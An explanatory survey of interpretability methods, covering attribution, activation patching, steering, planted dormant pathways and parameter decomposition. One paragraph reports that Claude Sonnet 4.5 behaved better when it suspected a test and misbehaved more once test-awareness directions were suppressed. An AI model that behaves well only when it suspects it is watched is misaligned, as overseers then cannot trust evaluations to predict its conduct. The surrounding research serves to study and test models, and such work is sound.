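Patching every component of a large model takes too long, since the cost grows in proportion to the number of components. Zhang and colleagues describe a common division of labour, in which gradients provide a quick ranking of components and interventions then test the most promising ones. For a component o and an output F, the predicted effect of replacing o with another value is

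change in F ≈ gradient of F with respect to o · (new value − old value)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every component. The estimate is accurate for small changes but can fail for large ones. For example, the gradient of OR at (1, 1) is zero, even though deleting both inputs changes the output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the substitute's features influence one another. Because the substitute may work differently from the original, they tested the graphs by editing features in the original model.

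When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first works out "Texas" and then looks up the capital. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", as this explanation predicts. In another test, the model was going to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Suppressing the feature for that word before the line began made the model write a different line, ending in "habit".

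These experiments are strong tests of mediation, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer, not just a worse one. They support a claim about mechanism for the tested steps on those prompts. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Grant and colleagues also note that some of the experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15, which may take the model far outside its natural distribution.

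Developers have begun to use steering in safety tests before release. In the tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour there might have been a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The company's researchers suppressed internal directions related to this awareness. The model then made such remarks less often, and it misbehaved more in some of the tests. This supports a control claim about those tests and is some evidence for a mediation claim, that the model's recognition of a test contributed to its good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how the model would behave if it had never suspected a test, because suppressing a direction may also remove other information it carries.

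## When an activation edit gives the right answer for the wrong reason

An activation edit can produce the output a researcher predicted and still mislead them about how the model normally produces it. In the invented three-unit network described earlier, forcing a unit to twice its usual maximum raised the output mostly through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. A researcher can see this by reading that network's equations, but in a language model they usually see only that the output changed as predicted.

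### Why edited activations leave the natural distribution

The numbers in an activation vector usually depend on one another, and an edit that replaces only some of them ignores this. Grant and colleagues give a proof for a simple case. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations, plotted as coordinates, fill a disc of radius r on ordinary inputs. Patching takes the first coordinate from one point, the source, and keeps the second coordinate of another, the target. If the source is (u1, u2) and the target is (v1, v2), both measured from the centre of the disc, the patched point is (u1, v2). Its distance from the centre is

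√(u1² + v2²)

The source (r, 0) and the target (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. The patched point (r, r) is √2·r (about 1.41·r) from the centre, well outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex shape (one with no dents or holes) safe from this is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. For other convex shapes, the proof guarantees only that some swaps leave the natural range. For two points drawn evenly at random from a disc, about 9 per cent of swaps land outside it.

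To find out what happens in practice, they compared edited activations with matching natural ones for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in the same model, with each activation replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- A version of distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns which directions to swap, in a model with 7 billion parameters.

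Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural distribution than natural activations were. This was true even for the SAE, which only encoded and decoded the activations, with no attempt to change the model's behaviour. They stress that these distances alone do not make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

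### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The effect of an unnatural activation depends on what the later layers do with it. If the next layer reads only the sum h1 + h2, adding 5 to h1 and subtracting 5 from h2 may produce a pair that never occurs naturally, but the next layer receives the same sum as before. More generally, a change v makes no difference to a layer with weights W if

W(h + v) = Wh, which means Wv = 0

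Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, and extend the idea to any change that doesn't affect later computation. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 0.5 has no effect, even if 0.5 never occurs with the vector's other values. Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. In the example with the sum, it doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can invalidate a claim about what h1 contributes through its own weight.

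Divergence is pernicious when it activates a dormant pathway and thereby undermines a claim about the natural mechanism. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with four inputs (a, b, c, d) and three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the class B activations gives the last two rows:

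| Activation (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

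The edit changes the answer to "A" both times, so the experiment succeeds by the usual standard. But for the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. Moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), switches unit 3 off and returns the sum to 0.

An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a signal from the context. After the edit, the network answers "A" when this signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the edit, "C" requires a signal of at least 1. Tests that keep the signal below 0.75 would miss this change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers, though nobody can test every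 context.

They also propose a way to reduce divergence while DAS is learning its directions. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. They then penalise the edited activation for differing from the average of these:

loss = DAS loss + ε · difference from the natural average

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary DAS loss. Both were more than 99 per cent accurate. The directions learned from the penalty alone also worked better on classes that the search had not used.

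The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that all dormant pathways stay inactive. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural. For example, the average of the two class A activations in the table is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as "A".

### The dispute over patching a direction

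Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a more specific danger, which arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the activation to

h_new = h + (v·h_source − v·h)·v

To change the output, the direction must differ between the two runs, and later layers must respond to it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

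- h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The disconnected unit h1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. The dormant unit h2 could affect the output but does not vary with the input. Only h3 carries the input through to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the source run has the input 3. Patching h3 gives the correct output, 3. Patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is again 2·1 + 1 = 3, although h3 still has its old value. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from h1 and adds part of it to h2, which changes the output.

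Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues had studied. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the name movers that read this signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little. Its hidden layer has 3,072 units but its output has only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in this hidden layer, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table gives the reduction in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. The patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a value above 100 per cent means that it did so on average.

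| Patch | Hidden layer of the feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward block, editing the direction works much better than editing the whole block, and the edit loses most of its effect when the part of the direction that provably cannot influence the output is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers do not read the direction, because every direction there is connected to something later.) Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction in it with an even stronger effect, which can hardly be evidence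 of something the block had learned.

They expect most feed-forward blocks between two communicating components to contain such directions, and think it implausible that all these blocks represent the variable. They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, which may help explain why fact edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

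The three-unit network gives some support to the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its division into disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is artificial. Rotating the axes used to describe the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of the faithful one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would require mixing activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream. The reply is reasonable if components are meaningful units, but a researcher who treats the whole layer as one space has less reason to accept it.

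Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation. They also found, however, that overfitting is a concern when the training sentences contain few names. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out other faults in the training procedure.

Both groups can agree that DAS sometimes finds good directions, such as the one in the residual stream. The practical lesson from their exchange is to repeat a successful patch with the disconnected part removed, and to compare it with a patch of the whole component. A large drop in the patch's effect in either test is a reason to investigate, even if the definition of an illusion remains disputed. Researchers can also check which earlier components write to the direction. Makelov and colleagues found that the heads that signal the name's position write to the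 residual-stream direction.

### Planting pathways to test the tests

In a real model, nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason, so it is hard to judge any method for detecting the wrong ones. Liu and Chen addressed this in a September 2026 preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, by adding dormant pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

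a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later feed-forward block, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly larger than u·x on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore inactive on all of them and leaves the model's decisions unchanged. An edit that pushes u·x above b activates the unit, which then pushes the output towards some answer.

Some planted pathways consist of new units, while others act through one existing neuron or spread their effect over 64. The hardest kind uses 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual. The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and to choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". If switching off the planted pathways flips the answer after a successful edit, the edit depended on them and was a wrong-mechanism success. The study covers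 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

One way to detect such cases is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones at the place of the edit. Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task in every model, and at most 0.62 on the other task. Chance is 0.5, and scores below it mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

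Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the edit:

1. Run the model on natural prompts, group the runs by answer, and record the normal range of each later feed-forward neuron for each answer.
2. Run the model with the edit and note its answer.
3. Repeat the edited run, but force every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears.

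In symbols, with LD for the logit difference,

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD with neurons held in range)) / typical natural |LD|

For example, if an edit produces an LD of 4 and holding the neurons in their normal range reduces it to 1, activity outside that range added 3 to the LD. If the typical natural LD is also 3, HPC is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. HPC is 0 when the divergence has no effect on later layers.

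This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen acknowledge that part of this success follows from how they defined the right answer. They defined it by switching the pathway off, which is almost the same operation as holding new units at their normal value of zero.

For pathways that kept every neuron in range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, the variant scored 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, both close to chance. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position in the text, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention.

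The benchmark also shows that an optimised search can strongly favour a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from those pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent, though it was much higher in Qwen. High accuracy in a DAS experiment is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if a shortcut is available.

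Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model on which it was tried. On the gender task, the share of DAS's successes that relied on the planted pathways fell from nearly all to less than 5 per cent, while DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. The penalty did not help enough when DAS was barred from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

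### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen used planted pathways to check what a test can detect. To see how often such pathways occur on their own, they also ran HPC on the unmodified models and counted the successful edits with a value above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits in any model and task had a value above 1.

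Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it would normally choose and the main directions of variation, to see whether it could succeed another way. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, this restricted search succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes exceeded the threshold. They took this to suggest that the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, and cite Wu and colleagues in support. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the restricted search's successes on verb agreement exceeded the threshold (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, 47 of 155 with four). All of these came from edits at the last word, which drove normally active neurons outside their usual range.

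The low rate is reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that did not. The Qwen cases are only candidates, because there is no planted pathway to confirm them. They came from a search designed to be difficult, so they do not suggest that 30 per cent of ordinary patching results are wrong.

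The only replications reported in Liu and Chen's preprint are their own reruns. The main conclusions held across three random seeds for the larger models, and two further seeds gave the same pattern for GPT-2 on the gender task. Individual numbers were less stable than these conclusions. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered HPC's score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

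### Later layers that compensate

Dormant pathways can also hide a real effect. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who showed that normally inactive components in large language models can take over when an earlier component is ablated. This self-repair, or "hydra effect", can make an important component seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2.

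An invented example has a main component a and a backup b:

- b = ReLU(2 − a)
- y = a + b

Normally a is 2, so b is 0 and y is 2. Ablating a sets it to 0, which raises b to 2 and leaves y at 2. The indirect effect of a is 0, even though a produced the whole output in the unedited run.

Path patching can partly fix this by holding the backup at its earlier value. With b fixed at 0, ablating a lowers y from 2 to 0. Both results are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether the goal is to disable the behaviour or to explain the original run. Ablating a alone will not disable the behaviour, even though a produced the original output. However, fixing the later components creates a state that the model would not reach by itself, so path patching can introduce its own divergence. HPC has a related weakness. Liu and Chen warn that when later neurons are restricted, still later ones can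 compensate, so the loss in the logit difference may be a poor estimate of how much the decision depended on the restricted neurons.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

An experiment can also mislead because the researcher's own tools do the computation. Sutter and colleagues' argument about powerful nonlinear maps, mentioned earlier, points to this danger, which already appears in a small invented network for AND. Its hidden units simply store the two inputs, and it outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is above 1.5:

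- h1 = x1
- h2 = x2

Suppose a researcher believes that the network uses a different algorithm with two variables. V is 1 if the inputs are equal, W is x1, and the output is V AND W. This also computes AND, since both inputs must be 1 for them to be equal and for x1 to be 1. The following map translates the hidden units into the researcher's variables:

| (h1, h2) | (V, W) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
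| (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The map translates the base input (1, 0) to V = 0 and W = 1. The swap replaces V with 1, its value on the source input (0, 0). The new pair (1, 1) translates back to h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, and the network outputs 1, which matches the algorithm's output. Every other swap succeeds too, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. But the comparison of the inputs happens in the map's translation of the activations and never in the network.

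The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. No rotation of (h1, h2) passes all the swaps for V in this example, so ordinary DAS would correctly reject the algorithm. But a rotation isn't always restrictive enough, since Makelov and colleagues found their direction in the feed-forward block using the linear version of the method. A fairer test would also include fitting the same kind of map to a wrong algorithm or a network with random weights. If the map fits those equally well, the good fit is little evidence about the network.

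### Steering that depends on layer, strength and context

Unnatural activations are less of a problem for someone who only wants to control a model. A steering vector that reliably stops a harmful behaviour is useful even if it works through a pathway the model never normally uses.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat some of Anthropic's experiments on steering a model with SAE features. They used one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features labelled by another language model. The basic method worked. Amplifying a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about breakfast.

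Other attempts went wrong in several ways:

- **Layer.** Steering worked best in the middle of the model. In early layers it tended to make the text chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect.
- **Strength.** For "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote about baseball. A tennis feature at strength 1 produced soccer, and only strength 2 produced tennis. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but hot tea at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to break down.
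- **Context.** A feature labelled as referring to hazards or influential experiences responded to the word "exposure" in general. Suppressing it also removed the word from a passage about photography.

Labels did not reliably predict what features did. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead. Features in three layers had this label but behaved differently. Amplifying a feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported strength.

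Ronge and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative, not representative, so we can't tell from them how often steering fails. They also fixed the random seed, and the published examples show only one continuation per setting. A small change in probabilities could turn baseball into soccer in one sampled text, which would be little evidence about what the tennis feature does. Repeated sampling and a comparison with random vectors of the same size would help distinguish chance changes from real effects. Still, a few easily found failures are enough to show that one impressive demonstration doesn't establish reliable control.

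They propose paying less attention to what a feature seems to represent and more to what manipulating it does. For steering, this means testing a range of strengths, layers and contexts, and recording side effects as well as successes. Another approach tries to keep the steered activations natural. Luo and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and Chen, trained a model of ordinary activations and used it to move steered ones back towards the natural range. This may prevent some of the damage from strong steering, but the planted pathways show that an activation can look natural where the researcher edits it and still affect the output through an unnatural route.

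## Reading, decomposing and editing the weights

The same weights process every input, so they contain the network's whole computation, including its response to inputs that nobody has tried. Activations record only one run, so a dormant pathway doesn't show up in them until something activates it, even though its weights are always present. In the small invented network described earlier, reading four equations was enough to find the route through h3 and its threshold, without running the network.

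A language model's weights are much harder to read, partly because there are millions or billions of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) also points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Each unit, and each weight attached to it, then contributes to many concepts.

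Even four numbers can be ambiguous. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) copies two inputs to two outputs. One way to split it is into a part that copies x1 and a part that copies x2:

(x1, x2) = (x1, 0) + (0, x2)

Another is into a part that writes the average of the inputs to both outputs and a part that corrects for the difference:

(x1, x2) = (s, s) + (d, −d), with s = (x1 + x2)/2 and d = (x1 − x2)/2

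Both splits are exact, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either, but the data may. If only one of the two inputs is ever non-zero at a time, the first split needs only one part at a time, while the second always needs both. Decomposition methods select splits that need fewer parts at a time.

### Reading an attention head directly

Attention heads are a good place to start, because much of what they do is plain multiplication. A head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector x_t at the current position into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns the vector x_s at each position it can look back to into a key. The head attends most to positions whose keys match the query:

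score(t, s) = (W_Q·x_t) · (W_K·x_s) = x_tᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

A function called softmax converts the scores into shares A(t, s) that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O then determine what the head adds to the residual stream at the current position:

output(t) = sum over s of A(t, s) · (W_O W_V) x_s

Elhage and colleagues (2021) studied the two products in these formulas instead of the four separate matrices, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach. The query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and the output-value product W_O W_V determines what it writes when it attends there.

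The products are easier to interpret because arbitrary numbers cancel out. Suppose a head's query is 2 on forms of "to be" and its key is 3 on the word "it". When "is" attends to "it", the score is 6. The head would behave identically with a query of 1 and a key of 6, so the individual values 2 and 3 are arbitrary. Wang and colleagues used the output-value product in the copying test mentioned earlier, when they passed a name's vector through a name mover's weights and checked which name came out.

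Each product in GPT-2 small is a table of 768 by 768 numbers, which people can read only if they already know which directions stand for "it" or for a name. Softmax also makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others, so a high score doesn't guarantee much attention. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the two positions, which gives a different query-key product for every distance. Feed-forward blocks are even harder to read, because the non-linear function between their two matrices means they can't be combined into one.

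### From whole networks to rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition searches for useful directions automatically. It splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with the aim that the network needs only a few parts for each input.

An early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used parts that were each as large as the whole network. APD used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on an input, kept the top k, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list its problems. A hundred parts need a hundred times as much memory as the network. In toy models, APD found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. The researcher also had to choose k in advance. Gradient scores are often poor estimates of causal effects, as the OR example and the tests of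 saliency maps showed.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A rank-one part consists of two vectors, u and v:

P = u·vᵀ, so P·x = u·(v·x)

It reads a single number, v·x, from its input and writes that number along a single direction, u. The full matrix is approximately the sum of its parts:

W ≈ u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + …

There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets concepts with overlapping directions have parts of their own.

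SPD defines importance by whether the network can do without a part. A helper network assigns each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A part with g = 1 must stay. For a part with g = 0, removing it completely, partly or not at all should make no difference to the output. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly from between 0 and 1

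and requires the altered network to give the original output. Setting every g to 1 would satisfy this trivially, so SPD also penalises high values of g. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that had defeated APD.

Partial removals help detect parts that cancel each other. Suppose a method splits a weight of 1 into 1 + 5 − 5 and classifies the last two parts as unimportant. Removing both leaves 1, so the split would pass a test that removes all unimportant parts together. Removing only the −5 gives 6, which exposes the cancellation.

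Random removals can miss the same problem when many small parts cancel each other out. If fifty parts of 0.1 replace the 5 and fifty parts of −0.1 replace the −5, the effects of random multipliers mostly average out, and the total typically differs from 1 by about 0.3. An adversary can shift the total by 5 by removing only the negative parts.

### Training against an adversary

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in spring 2026 adds such an adversary. Four of its eight authors work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

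L = β1·L_adversarial + β2·L_random + β3·L_importance + β4·L_frequency + β5·L_remainder

- L_random and L_adversarial measure how much the output changes when every part is multiplied by some m between its g and 1. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. L_random draws m at random. For L_adversarial, gradient ascent looks for the values of m that do the most damage.
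- L_importance adds up g^p over all parts, with p a positive number, and averages the total over all positions in the text. It keeps the number of important parts small.
- L_frequency is the same sum, but with each g^p multiplied by log2(1 + F), where F is the total of that part's g^p over the whole batch of text. It makes parts that are important often more expensive.
- L_remainder is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. VPD keeps this difference as an extra part whose importance is always 0, so that everything adds up exactly.

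The frequency term addresses a gap in the definition of a simple part. Two rank-one parts that write in the same direction can merge into one, since u·v1ᵀ + u·v2ᵀ = u·(v1 + v2)ᵀ, even if their functions are unrelated. Suppose each part is needed on 100 tokens, with no overlap. L_importance totals 200 whether or not they merge. L_frequency is about 1,530 for the merged part (200·log2(201)) and about 1,332 for separate parts (2·100·log2(101)), so minimising it favours separation. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best way to encourage simplicity.

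### What VPD found in a small language model

They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on general text, then decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, 9,972 stayed in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, at each position.

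The table compares the original model with several versions built from the parts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
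| All parts, the unimportant ones at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

As the last column shows, the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that running only the parts VPD identifies as important gives a model about as good as the original was after 12 per cent of its training. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 per cent, for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder. VPD replaced every layer, though in a far smaller model.

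The results were worse in the adversarial test, where Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would do the most harm. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A long enough search can therefore find a way to break the model without removing anything that VPD marked as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this because they aim to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. This requires that adding the parts needed on one input does not disturb the output on another. They do not want complete robustness, since an adversary can also exploit the tiny, meaningless effects of many unused parts. They are not sure how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers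 are likely to make.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block with only a few units active at a time. With each method's usual training, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active elements, under three ways of counting them. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to imitate each layer separately. With matched training, VPD no longer did better in every case, although its results depended less on which objective the test used.

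The evidence on how the number of parts grows with capacity is more favourable to VPD. Enlarging a transcoder tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, whereas VPD used about the same number of parts whether it had half the usual capacity or four times as much. This is because VPD requires unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. If it split one mechanism into many near-copies, one for each context, leaving the spare copies switched on would make the output far too large.

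To test whether the parts were interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several inputs on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD can also handle attention, which has been difficult for methods that decompose activations. Splitting W_Q and W_K into parts splits the query-key product into pairs, one query part with one key part:

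W_Qᵀ W_K = sum over pairs (c, c′) of v_c · (u_c · u_c′) · v_c′ᵀ

One such pair in layer 1 makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating its query part sharply reduced that attention, while ablating most other query parts hardly changed it. Another pair matches certain verbs, such as "is" and "seems", with an earlier "it". It roughly detects phrases like "it is", but it also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

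These findings show that VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always active, at least simple ones. The query and key parts behind the attention to recent tokens are important on 97 and nearly 100 per cent of tokens, respectively. This partly answers the worry that VPD's penalties, which favour rarely needed parts, might make it miss mechanisms that are active on most tokens. Those might include the mechanisms that matter most for safety.

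### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one of two searches for the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues required only that the parts they kept produce "her". Six parts were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. These parts form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other makes object pronouns more likely after "lost". The same six parts also gave the right pronoun for "The lady lost her crown".

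The six-part explanation failed the adversarial test, although it looks complete. When an adversary chose the strengths of all the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Pruning with the adversary present kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer on their own, but they don't suppress pathways that would predict other words.

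A second task, closing an angle bracket, shows how misleading a test without an adversary can be. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned network, with all unimportant parts left out, the probability stayed close to 1 after the same removal. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in many earlier studies that identify circuits by masking without an adversary.

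Even the larger graph does not describe a full mechanism. Its connections are gradient estimates of how strongly one part influences another on a single prompt, and they cannot be used to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete for this reason. The experiments give good evidence that particular parts mediate particular predictions, but only a partial account of the steps between them.

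Ablating weights has the same problems as ablating activations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it avoids having to choose a replacement value for an activation. Removing a rank-one part of a weight matrix subtracts u·(v·x) from the matrix's output. If the part adds much the same vector on every input, this amounts to zero ablation. In the bracket task, removing one such part in layer 3 essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because the part sets the usual size of the activations. Removing the other attention outputs in that layer lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498.

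### A hand edit to emoticons

A rank-one part has one direction for reading and one for writing, so a researcher can change what it writes without changing what activates it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a part in layer 2 that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but barely to other colons. They replaced its writing direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o", and the model then turned emoticons into surprised faces. Other researchers have edited weights by hand in an agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

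They compared the hand edit with LoRA adapters, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small, low-rank change to a matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding text than the hand edit, but not on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. The hand edit needed no training, and it was the first interpretable technique they tried. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked the task because the model has several parts devoted to emoticons.

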